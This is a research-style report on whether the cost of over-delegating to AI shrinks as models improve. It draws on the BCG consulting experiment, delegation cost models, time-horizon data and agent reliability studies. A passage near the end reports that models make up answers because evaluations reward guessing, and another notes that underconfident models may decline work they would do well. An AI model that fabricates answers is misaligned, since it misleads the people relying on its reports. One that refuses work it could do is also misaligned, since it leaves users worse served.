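# Does the cost of delegating beyond AI competence shrink as models improve?

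## What does it mean to delegate beyond an AI's competence?

Delegating to AI means giving a task to an AI system while a person or an organisation stays responsible for the result. A manager who asks a chatbot for a market analysis and forwards it to a client has delegated, and so has a programmer who leaves a coding agent (a model that takes a series of actions on a computer by itself) to rewrite a program overnight. Some of the work people delegate is work the system cannot do reliably. They accept the result anyway, because it reads well or would take too long to check, and then somebody acts on a mistake. Models have improved quickly since 2023, and people who study their use disagree about whether better models reduce this problem.

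The best-known evidence that the problem exists comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) came out as a working paper in September 2023, and the final version appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026. It compared consultants who had GPT-4, the strongest model available at the time of the experiment, with consultants who had no AI.

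### The consulting experiment

The experiment involved 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Each first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively.

About half of the consultants (385) worked on 18 product development tasks, such as inventing a shoe for a neglected market, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The other 373 got a strategy case about Kleding, a fictitious clothing company with a men's, a women's and a children's brand. They had to tell the chief executive which brand to invest in to raise revenue. A spreadsheet gave financial figures for each brand and looked complete, but interviews with company insiders held details that changed the conclusion, so consultants had to use both.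 Given the instructions and all the material, GPT-4 would recommend the wrong brand. BCG explains in its account of the experiment that the designers deliberately made the case complex enough for the model's first answer to be incorrect. A consultant with GPT-4 could still succeed by thinking the case through alone or by pushing the model to reason further.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
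|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Strategy case: average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Strategy case: coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Product tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

On the product tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their answers about a third higher. On the strategy case, consultants with GPT-4 did worse than those without it. The average drop across the two AI groups was 19 percentage points, which BCG reports as a 23% fall relative to the 84.5% scored without AI.

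The graders who scored the arguments for coherence did not know which brand was right, which put them in roughly the position of a client. They gave higher scores to the consultants who had used AI, even among those who picked the wrong brand. In that group, AI users scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than consultants who had worked without AI.

The group with the overview did worst on the case, even though its training, which took about 30 minutes, included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a warning not to rely on it heavily for this sort of problem. BCG suggests that the training may have made these consultants overconfident in their own use of the tool, but that is a guess. The evidence that the training did harm is weak, because the gap between 60% and 70.6% is statistically significant only at the 10% level. There is much better evidence that it failed to protect them,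 since they scored almost 25 points lower than the consultants without AI. The overview did help on the product tasks, where GPT-4 was good.

The harmful result comes from a single case, which the designers had tuned until GPT-4 failed at it, so it doesn't show how often consultants run into such cases in ordinary work. Several generations of models have since replaced GPT-4, and the 60% and 70.6% don't tell us how people would do with a current one. The explanation is also less certain than the effect. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) names over-reliance on the model's output as the mechanism. Random assignment establishes that access to GPT-4 lowered the success rate, but not that people trusted it too much. That is a natural inference, and many participants told BCG in informal conversations that they had found the model's reasoning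 very convincing. The experiment still shows that skilled people, with their bonuses partly at stake, did worse with the tool on work that most of them could have done without it.

### When is delegation a mistake?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the pattern a jagged frontier, an uneven boundary between the tasks an AI does well and the tasks it does badly. The boundary does not follow what people find hard. They designed the product tasks and the strategy case to be similarly complex for a consultant, but the two fell on opposite sides of it. The boundary also moves, and MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* includes change over time in its definition. People cannot tell which side a task is on from how it looks, and they may not adjust well even after seeing failures. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found no significant difference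 in reliance between cases where the tool had erred on easy tasks and cases where it had erred on hard ones.

Giving an AI a task beyond the frontier need not be a mistake. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function it gets right one time in three, runs thorough tests on each attempt, and keeps the first one that passes. The model is unreliable at this task, but the programmer loses only a few minutes because the tests catch the wrong attempts. Checking whether delegated work is correct is called verification. It can be done by a person, a test, a proof checker (a program that confirms each step of a mathematical proof), or another AI.

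So the useful notion is narrower than "delegating something the AI is bad at". *Over-delegation* is delegating a task when the expected result, after all checking and repair, is worse than if the person had done it. (The next section turns this comparison into a formula.)

Whether a consultant over-delegated depends on the expected result, not on how their own case turned out. Of the consultants who worked on the Kleding case without AI, 15.5% got it wrong, so one who used GPT-4 and chose the wrong brand might have made the same choice without it. Most of those who used GPT-4 got the case right, but that doesn't show that using it was wise. Consultants with GPT-4 and no overview saved about seven minutes and were 14 percentage points more likely than those without AI to choose the wrong brand for the company's investment. Unless seven minutes of a consultant's time is worth that added risk,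 they over-delegated, including those who chose the right brand.

A sensible delegation can still turn out badly. Suppose a firm's clerks misread three invoices in a hundred, and the firm moves the work to an AI that misreads one in a hundred. One of the AI's misreadings then loses the firm an important client. Someone will probably demand the clerks back, but if the mistakes are otherwise alike, the clerks would make three times as many. Counting every AI failure as a cost of over-delegation would therefore overstate that cost. Readers of incident reports can easily make this mistake, because the reports record the AI's failures but not how often the alternative would have failed.

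Over-delegation in this sense doesn't imply blame either. The expected result depends on how often the AI actually succeeds at that kind of task, whatever the person believed at the time. A consultant who couldn't have known that the Kleding case lay outside the frontier still had a worse expected result.

Whether a task is over-delegated also depends on who would otherwise have done it. In a later experiment, BCG (2024) had 480 consultants use GPT-4 for short data-science tasks beyond their own skills, such as writing code to merge and clean datasets, and compared them with 44 of the firm's data scientists. A consultant who cannot program may get a better script from the model than they could write alone, even if the script has faults. By the definition, that consultant has not over-delegated, but the firm might have, since it could have given the job to a data scientist. The consultant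 would also struggle to find the faults, so the task is beyond the consultant's competence as well as the AI's.

Delegating too little can also make work worse. On the product tasks, BCG found that consultants' final answers tended to rank lower the further they departed from GPT-4's draft, with each additional 10% of divergence associated with a drop of around 17 percentile points. This is a correlation, and weaker consultants may have edited more. Still, people get worse results when they keep work that the AI does better, so a blanket rule of delegating less would prevent some losses in quality but cause others.

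### Two views of what better models do

On the first view, over-delegation is a temporary problem, and the harm goes away as AI becomes competent at more tasks. BCG took this view in 2023, when it predicted that generative AI would soon be able to do tasks it was then unsuited to. Dell'Acqua and colleagues grant that a new model may bring any given task within AI's competence. Ethan Mollick, one of their co-authors, discusses a stronger version in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post on One Useful Thing, and credits it to Tomas Pueyo. In this version, human ability is mostly fixed while AI ability is growing fast. An AI may stay much worse at some things than at others, but this unevenness stops mattering if the AI becomes better than people even at its weakest tasks.

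This argument is stronger than it may first seem. Over-delegation requires a person who would have done the task better. If a model outperforms that person on every task in some line of work, the person cannot over-delegate to it there, however jagged its abilities remain. Mollick adds a reason to expect progress at the weak points in particular. He says AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, as they did with mathematics, and fixing one such weakness can make a whole group of tasks feasible at once.

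On the second view, the boundary of competence moves as models improve, but the harm need not shrink, because people start delegating harder work. Someone who finds a model dependable on an hour's work will try it on a day's work, then on a week's. When the model fails near its new limit, the mistake is part of a longer and more sophisticated piece of work, where it looks more plausible, takes more effort to find, and does more damage if nobody finds it. This can happen even if users are no more careless than before, because people choose what to delegate partly by how well the last task went.

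Mollick leans towards the view that AI's abilities will stay jagged, or uneven across tasks, and one of his examples shows how quickly the tasks people delegate can grow. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews (large syntheses of medical studies) in two days, which would otherwise take about twelve work-years, according to Mollick's source. The system was more accurate than human reviewers overall, so this was not over-delegation. But it could not open supplementary files or write to authors for unpublished data, and someone with expertise had to deal with the gaps. Checking all of the work by redoing it without AI would take about another twelve work-years.

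Some theory supports the claim that the unevenness lasts. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats a model as interpolating between points of knowledge, with its largest errors where the points lie far apart. Scaling the model up adds points, which improves average quality but leaves coverage uneven. Users mostly observe overall quality but still need to know how reliable the model is on their particular task. On this account, a task picked in advance tends to become safer as the points grow denser, which favours the first view. The account favours the second view only if users respond to the improvement by delegating tasks where the points are sparser.

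Evidence about human supervisors also supports the second view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people become less able to oversee AI agents as the agents grow more capable. It cites studies in which users took fluent prose or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy, and in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct once it had passed its unit tests (small automatic checks on separate parts of a program). The studies document these shortcuts but leave open whether the shortcuts do more harm with a strong model than with a weak one, since a strong model makes fewer errors for people to miss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people keep an advantage in areas such as reliability over long tasks, but its figures for agents come from 2024 and 2025 and are weak evidence about the agents people use now.

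The two views can both be right, because they often concern different comparisons. With a *fixed workload*, weaker and stronger models are compared on the same tasks. If researchers gave the Kleding case to a new group of consultants with a current model, and more of them chose the right brand, that would be an improvement on a fixed workload. With a *chosen workload*, people change what they delegate as models improve. To study this, researchers would have to follow the firm after it bought the new model. The consultants might keep giving it single cases, or they might give it the entire engagement, from planning the interviews to writing the final presentation, and have one partner read the presentation on the way to the client.

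The BCG experiment is of the fixed kind. The researchers picked the tasks and encouraged the use of GPT-4, and 97.6% of the consultants who had access used it at least once. Nobody had to decide whether it was sensible to give the Kleding case to an AI, or what to give it next. A rerun with a stronger model could fully confirm the first view for that case without testing the second. Testing the second would require recording what people delegate before and after they get a better model, then finding out how the work turned out, including the work that nobody checked.

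## When can a better model raise the cost?

To compare what people delegate before and after they get a better model, one needs a way of adding up the costs. When someone delegates a task, they or a colleague spend time checking the result. They repair the errors they catch, and the errors they miss do damage. The expected cost of one delegated task is therefore

expected cost = c + e × (1 − m) × r + e × m × L

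Here c is the cost of checking, e is the AI's error rate, and m is the chance that the check misses an error. Repairing a caught error costs r, and acting on a missed one costs L. If nobody checks, c is zero and m is 1. The costs can be measured in any unit, such as money or minutes of a skilled person's time, and c can include the price of running the AI.

The expected cost of doing the task by hand is the time it takes plus the person's own error rate times L, the cost of an error. Delegating is over-delegation when it costs more than this. On the Kleding case, the BCG consultants who had GPT-4 but no training saved 7 minutes and added 14 percentage points of error. They over-delegated if a wrong recommendation costs more than about 50 minutes of a consultant's time (7 divided by 0.14), which it almost certainly does when the advice is about where a company should invest.

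If a better model lowers e and nothing else changes, the expected cost falls. The cost can rise only if something else changes too, such as how often reviewers miss errors. Suppose a new model halves the error rate on the same tasks from 10% to 5%, but its errors look more plausible, so a reviewer misses 60% of them instead of 20%. (These numbers are invented.) Undetected errors then rise from 2% of tasks to 3%.

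The total cost is the sum over all the tasks that people choose to delegate. This total can grow for a harmless reason: a firm that delegates ten times as much useful work will pay for more checking. The harm from over-delegation is only the amount by which delegated tasks cost more than they would have cost by hand. Better models could change each part of the sum:

| Part of the sum | Question about better models |
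|---|---|
| e, on the same tasks | Do tasks that AI used to fail become safe to delegate? |
| Which tasks people delegate | Do people know where a stronger model will fail? |
| m, for a given effort at checking | Are the errors of stronger models harder to notice? |
| c and r | Does longer, less verifiable work cost more to check? |
| m, when people put in less effort | Do people check less when failures become rare? |
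| c and m, when an AI does the checking | Can AI systems check work that people cannot? |
| L | Do the remaining failures do more damage? |

Estimates of the time AI saves can leave out undetected errors, the last term of the formula. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, estimates the savings for an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the task by hand if no draft is good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reworks those figures for GPT-5. An expert needs 404 minutes for the average task, the draft takes about 4.5 minutes and the review 109, and graders preferred the draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert tries the model once and redoes the other 61% of tasks from scratch, the average is about 360 minutes, a 1.12-times speedup over working by hand. The speedup would be 3.56 times if bad drafts took no time to fix, so the size of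 the gain depends heavily on the repair cost r.

Both figures are calculated with m set to zero, which means the review catches every bad draft. Under the lower estimate, delegating saves 44 minutes per task. That saving would disappear if delegating added one undetected error in every ten tasks and each error took a little over seven hours to fix.

### Longer tasks, same failure rate

The example below, which is this report's own, illustrates how far people can cancel out an improvement just by choosing longer tasks. It uses the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The research organisation METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's results fit reasonably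 well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

An AI with a 50% horizon of one hour fails 50 out of 100 one-hour tasks. A later AI has a horizon of 16 hours, so its success rate on one-hour tasks is the sixteenth root of one half, or about 96%, and it fails about 4 out of 100. But if people give it 100 tasks of 16 hours each, it fails 50 again, and each failure wastes 16 hours of work instead of one.

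| 50% horizon | 100 tasks of | Failures | Hours of work completed | Hours of work lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 hour | 4 | 96 | 4 | 4% |
| 16 hours | 3.5 hours | 14 | 301 | 49 | 14% |
| 16 hours | 16 hours | 50 | 800 | 800 | 50% |

The first two rows compare the AIs on a fixed workload, where almost all of the failures disappear with the new AI. In the other rows, people choose the workload. They need only lengthen their tasks to about three and a half hours to lose as many hours in total as they did with the old AI. The failure rate can also stay the same when tasks are shorter than the 50% horizon. For example, someone who accepts one failure in five would give the old AI tasks of 19 minutes and the new AI tasks of about five hours.

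None of this makes the last row worse than the first, because people lose sixteen times as much work but also get sixteen times as much done. If checking, missed errors and damage all grow in proportion to the length of the task, the ratio of cost to benefit stays the same. It gets worse if one failed 16-hour task is harder to spot than sixteen failed one-hour tasks, or does more damage than all of them together.

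The constant failure rate is probably too simple. In a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted a later analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the rate falls as a task goes on. AIs then do worse on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon than a constant rate predicts. This is consistent with METR's finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, since a constant rate implies about three times. With the typical value that Ord reports for the decline, the later AI would fail about 12 of the one-hour tasks instead of 4. It would still fail 50 of the 16-hour tasks, because 16 hours is its 50% horizon. The gain on the fixed workload is therefore smaller than under a constant rate, while the result for the chosen workload is unchanged.

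People could also check the work along the way. Suppose a worker splits a 16-hour task into one-hour parts, checks each perfectly and redoes the failed ones. If the failure rate is constant within the task, the worker loses about 0.7 hours on average instead of 8, but has to do sixteen checks. Horizon data cannot establish that the rate is constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same horizon curve can arise when the failure rate rises, falls or stays constant during each task, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

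### When delegating pays the worker but not the institution

In the example above, people simply move on to longer tasks. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026, presented at ICML) instead models a worker who decides what to delegate based on their own interests. The worker is rational and knows how reliable the AI is, but has less at stake than the institution employing them.

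The worker chooses two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability d of delegating the task, and the other is the effort s spent on checking the AI's output. The task succeeds with probability

p = (1 − d)W + dA + d(1 − A)φ(s)W

where W is the worker's success rate by hand, A is the AI's success rate, and φ(s) is the chance that effort s reveals an AI error. The three terms are the three ways to succeed: the worker does the task correctly, the AI does it correctly, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and redoes it correctly. The cost is

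cost = (1 − d)H + d[K + V(s) + (1 − A)φ(s)H]

where H is the cost of doing the task by hand, K the cost of running the AI and V(s) the cost of checking. These are mostly the quantities of the earlier formula under other names: 1 − A is the error rate e, φ is 1 − m, V is c, and H is the repair cost r. The main addition is that a repair can fail.

With the default numbers that Huang and colleagues use, the worker gains 8 if the task succeeds, loses 6 if it fails, and bears the whole cost. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, and it counts only 0.3 of the worker's cost. The worker does one of three things:

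- manual work, with no delegation;
- verified delegation, where the worker delegates and checks;
- pure delegation, where the worker delegates and accepts whatever comes back.

Behaviour jumps between these because, for any given checking effort, the worker's payoff is a straight line in d, so each extra percentage point of delegation changes the payoff by the same amount. The worker does best by always delegating if that amount is positive and never delegating if it is negative. A tiny improvement in the AI can turn it from negative to positive, and the worker then goes from delegating nothing to delegating everything. The worker checks only if the first bit of effort catches enough errors to justify it.

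Suppose a worker has an efficiency of 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and cannot detect any AI errors. In the default setting, this worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, at a cost of 1, and the AI costs nothing to run. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure −6, a difference of 14, so working by hand gives an expected payoff of 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 1 = 3.5. Delegating to an AI with success rate A gives 14A − 6, which is higher once A passes 0.679.

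For the institution, a success is worth 14 + 12 = 26 more than a failure. It gets 26 × 0.75 − 12 − 0.3 = 7.2 from manual work and 26A − 12 from pure delegation, where A is the AI's success rate. Delegation is better for the institution than manual work only when A is above 0.738.

| AI success rate | What this worker does | Value to the institution | Value if the worker were a strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
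| 0.65 | Works by hand | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.70 | Delegates, no checking | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| 0.75 | Delegates, no checking | 7.5 | 9.9 |

A better AI makes the institution worse off in the second row and better off in the third. The institution is harmed only between about 0.68 and 0.74, where delegating already benefits the worker but not yet the institution. The loss is largest just after the worker switches to delegating, when the value drops from 7.2 to about 5.6, and it shrinks with every improvement after that.

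The last column applies the same equations to a worker with the highest checking ability that Huang and colleagues plot. This worker delegates and checks in all three rows, and each improvement in the AI helps the institution. At an AI success rate of 0.70, the institution breaks even with a worker who catches only about a fifth of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues plot the effect of raising the success rate from 0.65 to 0.70 for workers of every ability, and they too find that some institutions gain and others lose. The institutions that lose have workers who are efficient by hand but poor at checking, because these workers delegate at 0.70 but did not at 0.65.

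The jump is partly due to the straight line. In one extension, Huang and colleagues add a small cost that grows with the square of d, and some workers then delegate part of the time. This makes little difference for the worker in the table, who, at the size of cost they plot, would still go from delegating nothing to delegating everything as the AI's success rate rose from 0.679 to 0.693.

The harm arises because the worker and the institution have different stakes. If their payoffs were the same, the worker would switch exactly when switching helped, and a better AI could not make things worse. A freelancer who bears all the consequences of a mistake and judges the AI correctly therefore avoids this harm, but employees often don't. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which a rational person accepts an AI's answer despite being more accurate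 than the AI, because solving the problem alone isn't worth the effort.

### Harder tasks can reach the harmful interval later

The harm in the example above ends once the AI's success rate on that kind of task passes 0.74, which fits the optimistic view of better models. But people delegate many kinds of task, and an AI reaches 0.68 on some of them long before it does on others.

For a worker who cannot detect errors, the harmful interval of AI success rates runs from W − H/14 to W − 0.3H/26. It lies just below the worker's own success rate and is wider for tasks that take more effort by hand. AI causes no harm on tasks far below the interval, which workers still do themselves, or on tasks above it, where the institution gains. As AI improves, one class of tasks can leave the interval while a harder class enters it, so the total harm depends on how many tasks are in the interval at a given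 time and what they are worth.

In another example constructed for this report, an institution has 100 routine tasks with the payoffs above and 100 harder tasks where every payoff and cost is three times as large. The first AI succeeds on 70% of the routine tasks, and workers do the harder ones by hand. Compared with having no AI, the institution loses 1.0 on each routine task, or 100 in all. The next AI succeeds on 80% of the routine tasks and 70% of the harder ones. The institution now gains 160 on the routine tasks but loses 300 on the harder ones, so its net loss grows from 100 to 140 even though the AI improved on both. If a third AI reaches 80% on the harder tasks too, the loss becomes a large gain.

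So the harm persists only if people keep finding harder tasks to delegate, and these tasks are valuable enough for the losses on them to outweigh the gains on easier ones. The AI's success rate on the harder tasks must also fall inside the interval, which is only six percentage points wide in this example. A new model that raised the success rate on some class of tasks from 0.65 to 0.75 would skip the interval.

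Huang and colleagues also let difficulty vary, but they hold the AI fixed rather than following successive classes of task as it improves. They make the AI's success rate fall faster with difficulty than the worker's. Averaging over easy and hard tasks blurs the boundaries between gain and loss but doesn't remove the losses. With their numbers, the accuracy lost and the effort saved both grow in proportion to difficulty, so a worker who cannot detect errors makes the same choice at every level, and a succession of intervals couldn't appear. The claim that harder tasks enter the interval one after another is an inference from the model, and evidence is needed to show how often it happens.

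The interval of harm is wider when workers overestimate the AI. Huang and colleagues show this in another extension, where the worker believes the success rate is 0.70 when it is really 0.65. With that belief, the worker in the table would delegate too early and leave the institution with 4.9 instead of 7.2, a bigger loss than any under accurate beliefs. If this worker always overestimated the AI by five percentage points, harm would begin at a true success rate of about 0.63, and the interval would be almost twice as wide. Workers who underestimate the AI do more by hand, which prevents some of the harm and also some of the gains.

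An institution that can see how much workers check could pay them for it. Huang and colleagues find that a modest reward for checking leads more workers to verify and shrinks the region of harm, though real people may not respond this way. The reward doesn't help when a worker cannot detect errors. In their example, it covers only a fifth of the cost of checking, so this worker still wouldn't check. With a larger reward, the worker would check but catch nothing.

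### How far the model can be trusted

Huang and colleagues do not claim to have validated their model empirically, but they show how to estimate its quantities from data, using one clinician from Collab-CXR, a collection of X-ray diagnoses. They count a reading as successful only if it matches the experts on all 14 conditions. On 38 cases, the clinician succeeded 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI's output, while the AI alone succeeded 36.8% of the time. From these figures and the time spent, they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. Their equations imply that this clinician should read the images without AI.

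The percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 of 38 cases, so the apparent harm from AI is a difference of two readings. The clinician's recorded time was also longer with AI. Huang and colleagues get a saving by subtracting the estimated time spent on the interface, and they assume the institution's payoffs. The illustration shows that the model's quantities can be calculated, but it doesn't test whether a better AI would lower the quality of anyone's work. Their conference slides list measuring the gains and losses in real settings as future work.

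They also removed the cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI reading, about 5% of the total, because the model assumes that checking only catches real errors. A checker who wrongly changes sound work adds a cost, which both the model and the cost formula at the start of this section leave out.

The model is also static. It describes one worker, one task and one AI, with fixed abilities and fixed checking costs. An institution might notice that its results had worsened and change its rules, which would cut the harm short. Other changes could prolong the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification depends on scarce experts and slow feedback, and that this gap pushes firms to deploy AI without checking it.

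Workers' skills may change too. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model workers who gain skill through effort. In the basic version, where the AI is reliable and skills are fixed, a stronger AI always raises productivity. Once skills depend on effort, a stronger AI can lower productivity in the long run because people try less and learn less. They also find that average productivity can fall without any loss of skill. If an AI does better work when it succeeds but fails as often as before, people put in less effort, which leaves less human work to fall back on when the AI fails. Whether average productivity falls then depends on how quickly the returns to extra input diminish.

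In these accounts, AI can still do harm after it becomes good enough. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a model in which more accurate AI helps at first and does harm only past a threshold, when the loss of general knowledge outweighs the gain from better recommendations. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in the worked example above. The paper stresses that the reversal depends on how much effort people withdraw as AI gets more accurate, and on an assumption that different kinds of knowledge complement each other.

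## Do tasks that AI used to fail become safe to delegate?

When the tasks stay the same, better models can reduce the harm from over-delegation very quickly. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. On the first version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41% of the puzzles and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 75%. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares these scores with a human average of 64.2%. An average person who gave the puzzles to the first model and accepted its answers would have made about 23 more mistakes per hundred puzzles than by working alone. Doing the same with the second model would have led to about 11 fewer mistakes than working alone. Delegating the puzzles was therefore over-delegation only with the first model, unless the time saved was worth enough to make up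 for the extra mistakes.

When the third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026, ARC Prize, which makes the tests, reported that the best model scored 0.5%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model. The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, Astra scored 99.9%. The 62.7% run also cost $26,000, so the price of running the AI can be a large part of c.

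The optimistic view is strongest here because each new model turns some bad decisions to delegate into good ones, without users having to learn anything. Once the AI makes fewer mistakes than the person would, and its mistakes are no more damaging, the person can stop checking its work and still be better off than if they had done the task themselves.

### High averages and dependable results

Benchmark scores are averages, which can hide a lot of inconsistency. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks five times each and succeeds in 80% of the 500 runs. If all 100 failures fall on the same 20 tasks, a user can learn not to delegate those. If each task fails once instead, no task is safe to leave unchecked, even though a user who tries a task once will probably see it succeed. A very high average does imply dependable results on most tasks. At 99%, only five runs would fail, so at least 95 tasks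 must have succeeded every time.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Agent S3, an agent that operates a computer, running on GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. It therefore failed at least once on more than half of the tasks it could do. The 78% is the relevant figure for someone who can test every attempt, but the 36% is more relevant for an office that gives the agent the same job every week without checking the results.

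Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurements, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing and work with files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They dropped another 24 τ-bench tasks that contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Each agent did each task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword the requests the way a hurried user might type them, with typos and abbreviations.

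Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, and on GAIA it hardly changed. The team's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists scores for each agent. Every score except accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Agent with the best reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
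| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Higher confidence on successes than on failures | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

The researchers designed the reliability scores to be independent of accuracy, so it is easy to read too much into them. They score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The least accurate agent scores almost as high as the most accurate one because it fails consistently. For someone who delegates the same tasks throughout, going from 16.7% to 80% is a very large improvement, even though the consistency score barely changes. But the score does show that there are still many tasks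 on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

The most accurate agent also loses about a tenth of its accuracy when a request is reworded in casual language. Losses from rewording are mostly small on τ-bench, where an agent has few possible actions, but several models' accuracy drops sharply on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a completely different search.

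Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that this holds for a model with perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from perfect and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks. The point about harder benchmarks depends on which tasks people choose to delegate, since those who still delegate the old tasks keep the benefit.

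Some evidence suggests that models are becoming more reliable on simple tasks. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a test of 544 elementary questions about text and images, which measures whether models can answer each question and slight variations of it correctly every time. Google reports significant progress by frontier models over six months, but some weaknesses remain, and it is asking the public for everyday questions that models still get wrong.

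The Princeton results cover only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and consistency was hard to measure. An early version of the consistency score gave zero to every task whose runs disagreed at all, and some agents had found copies of GAIA's answers online. The team has since fixed both problems. The scores also don't compare the agents with people, who are inconsistent too. A customer-service clerk, for example, may grant a refund one day and refuse the same request the next.

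### Can models decline what they will get wrong?

If an AI declined the tasks it was about to get wrong, the person could do those and delegate the rest, which would eliminate over-delegation. Several of the models in the Princeton study state their confidence fairly accurately on average, but to decline the right tasks, a model must also be less confident on the ones it gets wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence can't be used to pick out the failures. If it declined 20 tasks out of 100, it would on average give up 16 successes and avoid only 4 failures, leaving 16 failures among the other 80 tasks.

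Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Newer models were clearly better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. But part of the improvement may come from higher accuracy alone. An agent that always claimed 80% confidence would be overconfident at 17% accuracy and perfectly calibrated at 80%, without getting any better at recognizing its own failures.

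Agents improved less at telling their successes from their failures. The last row of the table gives the probability that an agent was more confident about a random success than about a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent scored 0.54. On τ-bench, newer models are generally better at this, but earlier ones were so poor that dropping the least confident answers still mostly worked no better than dropping answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. On GAIA, most models had some ability to pick out their failures, but it has not improved noticeably, and some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones.

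These ratings come after the agent has done the work, so they could help a user decide what to check, but not whether to delegate the task.

OpenAI claims that models keep making things up because evaluations reward guessing, which may explain the slow progress. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Training for high scores on such tests therefore produces a model that guesses. There is a little evidence that this can change. In September 2025 a researcher at Princeton reported that GPT-5 guessed less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on a web-search benchmark called AssistantBench, and that more of the answers it gave were correct. The comparison covers only one benchmark and two models that OpenAI has since replaced,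 so it is weak evidence about how often current models admit that they don't know.

A model can also decline too much. If an underconfident model sends back work it would have done better than the user, the user ends up doing more work and getting a worse result.

### When human correction makes things worse

Once an AI is better than a person at some task, the person's corrections can do more harm than good. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) quotes an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people working with the AI 69%. People did 14 points better with the AI than alone, but 4 points worse than if they had simply accepted its answers. They must have overruled the AI when it was right more often than they caught it being wrong. The formula in the previous section left out this loss of accuracy.

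The example comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working separately. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which makes results from different tasks comparable). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* highlights that the combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Combining the two also led to losses on decision tasks and gains on creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have meant that the problem was going away.

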